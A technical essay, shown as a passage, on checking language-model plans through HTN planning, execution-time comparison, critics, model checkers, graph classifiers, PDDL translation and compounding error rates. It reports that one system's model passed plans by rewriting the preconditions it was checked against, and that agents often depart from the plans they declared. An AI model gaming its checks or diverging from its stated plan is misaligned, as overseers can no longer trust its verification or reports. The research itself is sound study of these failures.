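Checking that the final state satisfies every task takes almost no computation, but it would reject some good plans. If the tasks are to take a contract to a client for signature and then bring it back, no final state can satisfy both. The test would reject nearly every plan if it were applied to subtasks, because many of their results are temporary. For example, the first truck leg brings the package to ap1 only so that a plane can take it away. Someone therefore has to mark which results must last before the test can be used.

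SHOP's successor, SHOP2, lets whoever writes an operator protect a condition so that later actions can't make it false. With at(pck, ap2) protected, loading `pck` for the return flight would be inapplicable, and the planner would reject the answer at that step instead of at the end. The designers report in *SHOP2* (2011) that they didn't use this feature in the planning competition because they found it more convenient to put flags in the state, such as one that shows whether a truck is available.

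### Locally valid but globally flawed

A decomposition can achieve its own task but leave a state from which the remaining tasks can't be finished. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, call such decompositions locally valid but globally flawed. They found that the model usually gave good answers about small subproblems but occasionally gave a decomposition of this kind.

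To see how this happens, add fuel to the delivery domain. Let ap2 be near ap1 and ap3 far away. Both planes are at ap1 and can't refuel. `plane1` has enough fuel for one flight to either airport, and `plane2` has only enough to reach ap2. The task list is:

1. planeTransport(pckA, ap1, ap2)
2. truckTransport(pckA, ap2, destA)
3. truckTransport(pckB, srcB, ap1)
4. planeTransport(pckB, ap1, ap3)

For task 1, the model proposes using `plane1`. This answer passes the check because `pckA` arrives at ap2. But then no plane can take `pckB` to ap3, and the planner doesn't reach that problem until task 4. Using `plane2` for task 1 would have avoided this problem, but the query gave the model no reason to prefer `plane2`.

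When task 4 fails, ChatHTN receives only ∅, with no information about the cause, so it goes back to its most recent choice and works backwards from there. A planner that recorded which action had used the fuel could go straight back to task 1.

Suppose the library has one method for each truck leg, and the model, if queried, proposes using a different truck. The search then goes like this:

- At task 4, the planner queries the model about the long flight, and the answer fails. That is one query.
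- It returns to task 3 and queries the model about the truck leg. The new answer works but leaves the trucks in different places, so the planner reaches task 4 in a new state and queries again. The total is now three.
- It returns to task 2 and queries the model about that truck leg. This answer works too, and the planner goes through tasks 3 and 4 again, at a cost of three more queries. The total is now seven.

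None of the seven queries could have helped, because the mistake was in task 1. If *k* such truck legs lie between the mistake and the dead end, the number of wasted queries is *q*ₖ = 2*q*ₖ₋₁ + 1, with *q*₀ = 1, so *q*ₖ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Four truck legs would waste 31 queries, one more than the limit Xu and Muñoz-Avila set in an experiment where their planner ran out of queries on larger problems.

This case is bad because every new answer works and leads to a new state. If the model proposed the same truck as the method, ChatHTN would detect the repeated state and stop sooner. Even when the planner gets back to task 1, it has already used its one query for that task in that state, so the run fails.

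ChatHTN plans the whole delivery before any plane moves, so the damage is limited to wasted queries or a failure to find a plan. An agent that carried out each decomposition as soon as it passed the check would have flown `plane1` to ap2.

### Comparing expected and observed results

A check during execution can detect that the plane is grounded. The plan expects `plane1` to be at ap2 after the flight step, but a camera at ap1 would show that it hasn't left.

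*Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) describes a system that makes this comparison for a simulated kitchen robot. A language model splits a task such as serving wine into high-level steps, then splits each step into basic actions. Before the robot acts, a symbolic validator simulates the result and reports any violated condition to the model, which tries to correct it. During execution, the validator compares the expected state with a list of objects and relations taken from the robot's camera, and a difference between the two means that something has failed.

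They tested the system on 12 tasks that need between 8 and 41 steps. Their main measure is how much of a reference plan the model's plan gets right before its first mistake. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 94.2% with the validator and 49.0% without it. Phi-3, a much smaller model, scored 59.7% and 54.3%. The validator probably helped Phi-3 less because the model that writes the plan also has to correct it. Corrections raised the share of high-level steps whose basic actions passed the check from 16% to 80% with Gemini, but only from 27% to 37% with Phi-3.

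People wrote the conditions for the basic actions, but the language model wrote those for the high-level steps. When a high-level plan failed the check, the model revised the conditions instead of the steps, so a plan could pass because the model had changed the test. The plans were also two to three times as long as necessary, partly because corrections added steps.

Even when the plan was right, the simulator carried out only about 95% of the planned actions on average. Petruzzellis and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the simulator, made worse by the unnecessary actions. These failures show why a robot needs a check during execution, but their main results don't show how often the comparison correctly detects a failure.

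*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison without a formal model. Many agents query the language model before every action, which is slow and expensive. Having the model write several actions at once takes fewer queries, but the agent may carry on after one fails. In one example, an agent fails to put a cup into a closed oven and then switches the oven on anyway.

In their method, the model writes up to five actions at a time and states what each should produce. After each action, a program compares this expectation with what the agent observes. If they match, the agent continues. Otherwise it discards the remaining actions and queries the model again. The program skips the comparison for actions with unpredictable results, such as looking into a drawer.

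They tested the method on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), text-based science tasks (ScienceWorld) and household tasks with camera images (EB-Habitat). These are average scores out of 100 across several models, with the token cost relative to querying before every action:

| How the agent acts | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per query | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 1 |
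| Several actions, no comparison | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| Several actions, with comparison | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The comparison recovers essentially all of the lost performance and still cuts the cost by about a third. It also beat a simpler agent that queries again only when the environment reports an error, scoring 3.7 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.2 points higher on ScienceWorld.

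The comparison was almost always right on text but less reliable on images. Zhu and colleagues labelled 300 image cases by hand and divided them by difficulty. In the easy cases, the action had failed and nothing had changed, and the program was right on 202 of 232 (87%). In the hard cases, the action had changed something, and the program had to determine whether it was the expected change. It was right on 44 of 68 (65%).

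The easy cases are probably more worrying. The published precision and recall fit these counts exactly if every failed action was a mismatch and every successful one was a match. In that case, the 24 errors on hard cases were false alarms, which only lead to an extra query, and the 30 errors on easy cases were false acceptances, where the check passed a wrong result. The accepted-answer error, the share of passed results that were wrong, would then be 30 out of 74, or 41%. This rate is high partly because most actions in the sample had failed.

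The agent still scored as well as one that queries before every action. Zhu and colleagues explain that a missed failure often shows up at a later step, when another expectation isn't met.

Neither system would catch the other three delivery problems, because in each case the observed result matches the expected one. `pck9` goes to the wrong city as the operators predict, the return flight brings both packages to ap1 as planned, and `plane1` reaches ap2 with `pckA` on board. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the strategy is right.

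### Agents that depart from their plan

A passed check also applies only to the sequence of actions that was checked. This is no problem if a program carries out ChatHTN's list action by action. But many agents receive the plan as text, and the language model then chooses each action itself, so the sequence it carries out may differ from the one that was checked.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three open models followed their own plans. Each model wrote a plan, then acted one step at a time with the plan in its prompt. A rule-based program checked whether the model had carried out all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions.

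On household tasks, web-page tasks and software repairs, agents kept to their plans in about 22 to 45% of runs for eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, and in 12% for the ninth. On another set of website tasks, they did so in 42 to 68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often on the household tasks, keeping to 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5 to 21% of those with six or seven.

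These rates are uncertain because it's often unclear what counts as following a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). The program also tested only the order of the steps, not whether they worked.

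Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, likewise found that programming agents follow the plans they are given to varying degrees.

Enforcing the plan with a program removes the problem but doesn't make the plan good. When Oota and colleagues had a program carry out a fixed plan, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 56% for DeepSeek-V4, from 54% to 55% for Qwen3.6 and from 15% to 52% for Gemma 4. DeepSeek-V4 reached 84% when the program instead split the task into subgoals and coordinated work on each.

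### Finding the error after acting

In a simulation, going back takes only computing time and queries. During execution, the agent has to repair the real situation, and how hard that is depends on the action. If the agent loads the package onto `plane1` and then finds out that the plane is grounded, it can unload the package and use `plane2`, which takes a new query and a few extra actions.

If the agent finds out at task 4 that no plane can reach ap3, the fuel is already gone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can change its later actions but can't undo irreversible ones. Only a check made before such an action helps, and for the fuel problem that check has to simulate all the remaining deliveries, not just the next flight.

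## Checking plans when there is no formal model of the domain

Most agents write their plans in ordinary language, for example "take the parcel to the airport, put it on the evening flight and have a courier collect it". Nobody has written operators for these steps, so no program can compute the state after each one, and a sound simulation check is impossible. Developers instead have a language model judge the plan, have a language model translate it into a formal language for a checking program, or train a classifier to score it. They can also have the model describe the problem formally and leave the planning to a classical planner. All four approaches can let a wrong plan through, for different reasons.

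### GPT-4 as the judge of its own answers

Early hopes for self-checking rested on an idea from complexity theory: for many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that this would help a language model that mostly retrieves text similar to its training data. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem:

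- Game of 24, which asks for a sum that makes 24 from four given numbers
- graph colouring, in which linked points of a network must have different colours
- Blocksworld, which is about restacking blocks one at a time
- Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names

GPT-4 wrote an answer and was then asked in a separate query whether it was correct. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the system stopped. Otherwise, the next prompt included the criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a conventional program checked the answers (VAL for the plans). The first three columns below show how many of 100 problems each version solved, using the type of feedback that worked best for the version with the program. The last two columns come from a separate count of GPT-4's verdicts.

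| Problem | No check | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Answers GPT-4 passed that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 21% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 96% | 83% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 15% | 33% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 97% | 40% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld, and much less than VAL did. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. The system then moved on to worse answers and ran out of rounds, so it did worse than GPT-4's first guess.

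The last column is the accepted-answer error, which depends on the planner as well as the judge. Let *w* be the share of proposed plans that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong plans that the judge passes, and *r* the share of correct plans that it rejects. The accepted-answer error is then

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

In the Blocksworld test, *w* was 0.69, *a* was 0.186 and *r* was 0.155, which gives an accepted-answer error of 33%. If only one plan in ten had been wrong, the same judge's error would have been 2.4%. That figure is probably too low, because a better planner's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

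When a model judge wrongly accepts a plan, it has usually made a factual mistake about the state. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held. In the delivery example, it might approve loading the package onto `plane2` because it was wrong about where `plane2` was.

### Critics outside the model

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model should only propose plans and that separate critics should test them. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether every action is possible or a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preference, and a language model can serve as one. Each critic can reject a plan without giving a reason, name one error or list them all. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt, and the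 system returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it. People help write the domain model and clarify the request, but they don't have to correct each plan.

With VAL as the critic, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in a delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed a valid plan.

VAL needs formally defined operators, so a second test, on travel planning, is closer to the problem here. In this test, small functions called critics each checked one requirement, such as the budget or a varied choice of attractions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best earlier prompting methods had solved 0.7% of the problems. Using critics raised this about sixfold within ten rounds, but only to around 4%. The language model could write many of the critics itself and, with light supervision, list which ones were needed.

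The system is sound only relative to its hard critics. It can falsely accept a plan that breaks a requirement nobody wrote a critic for, such as an affordable itinerary that includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed.

Critics can check more of a plan when the agent uses software tools, because each tool has a declared list of arguments. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a five-part checklist for such plans. It covers whether the tools and arguments exist, whether each value is available before a step uses it, whether the agent has gathered the information it needs, whether stated prerequisites hold, and whether changes are consistent with earlier steps. A plan can pass all five checks and still not do what the user asked, for example by booking a flight on the wrong day.

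Even partial checks may be a better use of resources than elaborate prompting. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the most expensive prompting strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. They advise developers to block inapplicable actions with a validator instead.

### What newer models changed

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results from self-checking. They gave the model the preconditions and effects of every action and had it go through the plan step by step, checking the preconditions and working out the next state. The model revised the plan until it judged the plan correct or reached a limit on the number of rounds. VAL scored only the final plans and gave the model no feedback.

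Self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques, self-checking did almost as well as feedback from VAL on a larger Blocksworld set. But on delivery problems with up to four cities and eight packages, success rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld.

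These results contradict the broad claim that language models can't check plans, but they don't show that a judge can check plans without a formal model of the domain, because the prompt contained one. The language model itself did the checking that ChatHTN's planner does in code.

A judge's verdict can also change from one run to the next. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, with a reference answer for each. The measured success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 on one of them.

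Developers can make a judge stricter. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and has a vision-language model answer yes or no before each action that would change something. The program computes the probability of "no" and blocks the action if that probability reaches a threshold θ, rather than taking the more likely answer. Lowering θ reduces false acceptances but causes more needless interruptions. This kind of check works even when the agent chooses actions as it goes, but, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it can't test actions the agent hasn't generated yet.

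### Translating the plan for a model checker

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared direct judging with translation on a simplified version of PlanBench's plan-checking task, where the only question is whether a plan is valid.

On the formal route, the language model turns the plan and its description into a system of states and transitions. It then writes the goal in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds over time. NuSMV, a program called a model checker, tests whether the system satisfies the goal. For the plane leg, the translation would go like this:

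1. Make a true-or-false variable for each fact, such as "the package is in `plane1`".
2. Set the starting values.
3. Write each action as a change that happens only if its preconditions hold.
4. Add a stage counter so that loading, flying and unloading happen in that order.
5. Write the goal as F(at(pck, ap2)), which means that the package is at ap2 at some point.

If NuSMV can't read the result, the plan stays undecided. These are the results in percent, with undecided plans left out of every column except their own:

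| Model and route | Accuracy | Undecided | Passed plans that were wrong | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 99.59 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, formal | 95.89 | 6.87 | 0.56 | 6.66 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.37 | 0 | 3.00 | 32.01 |
| GPT-4o, formal | 52.06 | 34.61 | 40.81 | 54.46 |

If an undecided plan counts as a failure, the formal route's accuracy with GPT-5 falls to 89.3%. The formal route also took about three times as long as direct judging, which needed only GPT-5's low reasoning setting.

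When GPT-5 translated plans into a formal model for NuSMV to check, it accepted hardly more wrong plans than when it judged them directly. It lost accuracy mainly by rejecting valid plans, probably because a translation has many parts and most mistakes in it block part of the plan. For example, if the model forgets to record that `plane1` starts at ap1, the loading action never takes effect and the package never arrives. NuSMV then correctly reports that the goal fails in the translated system, but that system doesn't match the plan.

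A translation can also be too permissive. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. In the encoding itself, an action whose preconditions fail changes nothing, so a plan with an impossible but unnecessary step could still pass. The goal F(at(pck, ap2)) is also true even if a later step takes the package away. VAL would reject both plans. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, calls plans that pass a checker "verifier-confirmed" instead of correct, because the checker tests only the requirements in its contract.

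Formal checking still has advantages. People can read the translation, correct it and run it again, and checking the same translation always gives the same result. When a plan fails, NuSMV can produce the sequence of states that shows why. Users can also add requirements, such as that `pck9` never leaves its city, and the checker tests them at every stage.

### Why textbook problems may flatter a judge

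PlanBench has been public since 2023 and its domains are much older, so GPT-5's training data probably included many similar problems. The task descriptions also state every action's preconditions and effects. A typical agent's plan comes without them, so the judge has to supply them from general knowledge.

Human judges may not even agree on a verdict to compare with. Oota and colleagues report that two people judging whether agents had followed their own plans agreed with a kappa of 0.42 on Gemma 4's runs but only 0.19 on the 18 runs by Qwen3.6.

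Plan length matters too, but most tests measure how well models write long plans, not how well they judge them. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), success fell for every model as the required plan grew from 2 to 16 steps. Feedback from a symbolic checker raised success by as much as 16.5 percentage points on problems needing up to 14 steps. The models did poorly on the longest problems partly because their output was limited. Doubling the limit helped substantially with the checker's feedback but very little without it.

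In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. They found that this depends on the domain.

In what they call a well-formed domain, every effect of an action really changes something. Loading a package always takes it from a place where it was and puts it in a truck where it wasn't. To find out whether a fact holds, the network can then count:

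value now = value at the start + times made true − times made false.

A transformer can learn to count in this way over plans of any length, even if the longer plans involve more objects. The delivery domain is well-formed as long as no truck drives to its current location.

Counting fails when an action that makes a fact true can be taken when the fact is already true. In one example from Sarrof and colleagues, a robot recharges its battery whenever it moves, even if the battery is full. After three moves and one discharge, the count doesn't show whether the battery is charged. The network has to find the last action that affected the battery, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that some such domains fall outside the class of problems for which they can guarantee success on longer plans. The same is true of some domains in which an action's effect depends on the current state, such as a switch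 that turns a lamp on if it's off and off if it's on. Their experimental results matched the theory.

The proofs apply to networks that read a plan and give a verdict without first writing out the state after each step, so they don't set a limit for GPT-5. But they give a reason to expect that a judge with a near-perfect score on short plans in one domain could fail on long plans in another.

### Looking for missing and misplaced steps

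*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks household plans that come without a list of preconditions. A language model translates the task into temporal logic, then examines each action in the plan alongside the neighbouring actions and decides whether to keep it, delete it, move it or add a missing step before it. The process repeats until the plan stops changing.

The paper's example is a plan for making tea that includes pouring the tea twice but never adding a tea bag. The corrected plan adds the bag and drops the second pouring. For a shorter version of the task, the formula is F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve). This formula requires all three steps to happen at some point but doesn't specify their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

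The test used 71 household instructions and compared each plan with a reference. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, wrote the original plans. These are the average numbers of errors per plan:

| Version | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| VerifyLLM with Llama 3.2 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM with Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
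| With Claude, without the logic translation | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

When Claude checked the plans, it supplied on average about one missing step for every nine plans. When the small Llama model checked them, the plans were missing more steps afterwards than before. Removing the logic translation made almost no difference, so nearly all of the improvement came from Claude's own judgement.

The drop in order errors looks large but may have little to do with order, and some of it could come from shorter plans. The measure is the length of the plan minus the number of positions at which the plan and the reference have the same action, so deleting surplus steps from the end of a plan lowers it even if everything else stays in the wrong order. The measure of extra steps counts each action only once, so it wouldn't reflect the removal of repeated steps.

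A false acceptance here means accepting a plan that reads well but omits a necessary step, like the tea plan without a tea bag. The results suggest that this is the hardest kind of error for such a checker to find.

### Scoring the plan as a graph

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that fluent descriptions of the steps can mislead a language model into missing errors in how the steps connect. They train a separate classifier to check plans that use software tools. In one of their examples, a user wants to add reverb to a narration, mix it with music, draw the waveform of the result, colour the drawing and search the web for similar images.

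The program turns the plan into a graph. Each node combines a step's description with the tool chosen for it, and arrows show which steps follow or depend on others. For each node, the program computes how much better the description fits the chosen tool than the most similar alternatives. For each arrow, it computes how well the first tool's output types match the second tool's input types, and how often the two tools follow each other in good plans. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes, turns all this into a score for the whole plan and a risk score for each step and each arrow.

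Training such a classifier requires wrong plans with the errors marked, and these are rare. Hao and colleagues make them by corrupting good plans in three ways:

- They replace a tool with another one, usually a similar one.
- They drop one or more steps and connect the steps on either side.
- They squeeze several steps into a single unsuitable one.

Each tool in the corrupted plan must still accept the input it receives. For example, the program can drop the colouring step because an image search also accepts an uncoloured drawing. A simple type check would pass that plan, so the classifier has to learn more than whether the types match. Because the program introduced the error, it can mark the exact node or arrow that is wrong.

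The target score for a whole plan is *y* = exp(−*c*/τ), where *c* is the total penalty for the corruptions and τ controls how quickly the score falls as *c* grows. An intact plan scores 1. Dropping several steps closely related to the request lowers the score more than swapping in a near-identical tool.

When a new plan scores too low, a language model receives up to three risky steps and three risky connections, with a few candidate tools for each. It may make at most three edits, and the program keeps the new plan only if its score is higher. Hao and colleagues tested this on four sets of 500 requests. This is the percentage of plans that matched the reference exactly when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go:

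| Test set | No correction | GPT-4o revises alone | Type check, then revision | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (AI tools) | 34.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 43.8 |
| Multimedia | 49.6 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| DailyLife | 72.8 | 48.2 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| UltraTool | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o made its plans worse on all four sets when it revised them without outside help. GNNVerifier improved them on all four, though on UltraTool it barely beat the type check. The connections between steps matter, since the HuggingFace score with a network that ignored them was 33.0%, lower than with no correction. The gains were smaller when the original planner already used the graph of compatible tools, with the HuggingFace score rising only from 41.2% to 43.8%.

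These percentages describe the plans after correction, so they don't show how many wrong plans the classifier accepted. More than half of the corrected HuggingFace plans still differed from the reference, although some of those may be good plans.

This classifier wrongly accepts a plan when it looks like the good plans in the training data but doesn't fit the request. Hao and colleagues open with a plan that swaps the inputs of two tools, a poster and a chart. Both are images, so the types still match. The corrupted plans used in training include neither swapped inputs nor misread requests, so the classifier may be worse at catching them. The classifier also needs thousands of good example plans for a fixed set of tools, which many agent developers don't have.

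### Letting a classical planner write the plan

La Malfa and colleagues use the language model to write the planning problem instead of the plan. The model first turns the request into a structured summary and then into PDDL, the standard language for describing operators, starting states and goals. A classical planner then searches for a plan. If something goes wrong, messages from the planner and VAL guide up to four rounds of repairs to the PDDL. Finally, the model translates the plan into ordinary language.

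The benefit depends on the model. GPT-5.4 did poorly on PlanBench's delivery problems by itself but reached 100% with the planner, whether the names were ordinary or disguised. On another set, which combines deliveries with stacking, its score rose from 21.3% to 90.0%. Gemini-3-flash was already at about 97% and stayed there. On calendar, meeting and trip problems, which are hard because many constraints must be satisfied at once, neither model's score changed much. On hard Sokoban puzzles, GPT-5 rose from 34% to 40%, but Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 78% to 20%.

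The planner's output is correct relative to the PDDL, so the remaining risk is that the PDDL describes a different problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites worrying but old results for GPT-4o on Planetarium, which tests translation from ordinary language into PDDL. A program could read 96.1% of the problem descriptions GPT-4o wrote and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original request. So about 70% of the descriptions would have led to a plan for the wrong problem, and VAL would have passed all of those plans. GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench suggest that newer models translate familiar problems far better.

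A false acceptance of this kind is easy to overlook because everything after the translation is sound. Suppose the request is to deliver the package to `dest`, but the model writes the goal as `at(pck, ap2)`. The planner finds a plan that satisfies this goal but leaves the package at the airport. La Malfa and colleagues warn about loose goal conditions in the instructions for the model that manages the repairs.

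An agent that can try things out can also test a formal model against experience. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar video games by writing a program that predicts what each action will do. One test checks whether the program reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. When the agent carries out a plan, another program compares the predicted screen with the real one after each step and stops at the first difference. The first test covers only situations the agent has already met. If the agent had never tried to fly a grounded plane, its program could leave out the rule that grounded planes can't fly and still pass.

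## How repeated queries raise the chance of failure

Suppose ten packages have to fly from ap1 to ap2 and the library still has no method for planeTransport. ChatHTN doesn't keep the model's answers, so it queries the model separately about each plane leg. The exposure, which is the number of separate occasions on which a model error could spoil the plan, is therefore ten. With a correct hand-written method, it would be zero for any number of packages.

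Let *p* be the probability that one answer is wrong, so that the answer is right with probability 1 − *p*. If the answers are independent, a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, and the probabilities multiply:

P(all *n* answers are right) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For ten answers and an error rate of 10%, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A model that is right nine times out of ten gets the whole plan right only about one time in three. The same formula gives these chances of a plan without errors:

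| Error rate per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

As long as *np* is well below 1, the chance of failure is close to *np*. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows about ten times as many answers at the same risk.

In ChatHTN, *p* has to cover both the prose answer and its restatement as operators, since a mistake in either one spoils the result.

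### When errors come together

Independence between errors is a strong assumption. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that a plane can pick up a package anywhere in the same city. It will probably make that mistake on every plane leg where the package isn't at the airport. Such errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. If the model gets either all queries of one kind right or all of them wrong, a 10% error rate gives a 10% chance of failure whether it answers one such query or ten.

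An error in one answer can also make errors in the others less likely. Suppose the ten packages leave from ten different airports, each with its own plane, but one plane is away and the model always assigns each package to its own airport's plane. To someone who doesn't know which plane is away, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, yet the plan is certain to contain exactly one wrong answer.

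These two cases are the extremes. If the answers have error probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, then whatever the connection between them,

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

The lower limit holds because there is at least one error whenever the riskiest answer is wrong. The upper limit holds because adding up the probabilities counts every possible failure at least once, and those with several errors more than once.

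If a plan depends on ten answers, each with a 10% error rate, its chance of failure is between 10% and 100%, and is 65% if the errors are independent. With a 1% error rate, the range is 1% to 10%, and independent errors give 9.6%. So when errors are rare, the formula for independent errors is close to the worst case, and correlation can make the plan much safer than the formula predicts but only slightly riskier.

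Correlation between errors changes how wrong answers are spread over plans, but not their average number per plan, which is *np*. With ten answers and an error rate of 10%, a failed plan contains 1.5 wrong answers on average if the errors are independent, and ten if they are identical. Developers can look for this difference in their own failed plans.

There is good evidence that a model's errors on the same task are strongly correlated. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate on such tasks is around one half, so if repeated attempts were independent, ten in a row would all succeed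 about once in a thousand tries. Instead, they would all succeed on at least a third of the tasks.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model tends to get certain benchmark questions wrong together. Ali detected no pattern when the answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. ChatHTN's queries share most of their wording, so one misleading phrase could cause errors in many answers at once.

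Spreading the queries over several models would not make the errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are also correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

### A wrong action or no plan

A sound check turns model errors that would have become wrong actions into failures to find a plan. An imperfect check does this for only some errors, and the rest still become wrong actions.

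Take a plan that needs ten answers, with independent errors at a rate of 10%, one attempt per answer, and a check that never rejects a correct answer:

| Check | Correct plan | Plan with an error | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Passes a quarter of wrong answers | 35% | 11% | 54% |
| Sound | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The check doesn't make a correct plan any more likely unless the planner uses the rejection to try something else.

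The errors that get past an imperfect check also add up. In the middle row, only 2.7% of accepted answers are wrong, but 24% of the plans the planner returns contain at least one wrong answer. A judge that looks reliable on single answers can therefore be unreliable on a long plan.

Having no plan can be worse than having a flawed one. Without a check, nine of the ten packages would still arrive on average, if each mistake affects only its own package. With a sound check, one failed leg can leave the planner with no plan for any of them. The dispatcher could limit the damage by planning each delivery separately, but the planner would then miss conflicts between deliveries, such as two that need the same fuel.

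### Whether the error rate stays constant

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ also assumes that the last answer is as likely to be wrong as the first. A more general version drops both assumptions. Let *h*ᵢ be the probability that answer *i* is wrong, given that all the earlier answers were right. Then

P(all *n* answers are right) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, *h*ᵢ is called the hazard rate. The simple formula is the special case in which this rate is constant.

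In May 2025, Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard rate. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, where a task's length is the time a human takes to do it. If the hazard rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks.

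The model also predicts that the length an agent can manage 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. (Those lengths are long out of date. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.)

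A constant hazard rate would fit a simple explanation, in which a long task is a series of subtasks, failing any one fails the whole task, and agents rarely recover from a mistake. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A newer analysis of METR's data used a formula that lets the hazard rate change:

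P(success on a task of length *t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ).

The hazard rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls over time if *k* is below 1. For AI models, *k* was around 0.6, with little change between older and newer models, and for humans it was about 0.37. The progress came from changes in λ, which lowered the hazard rate at every point in the task.

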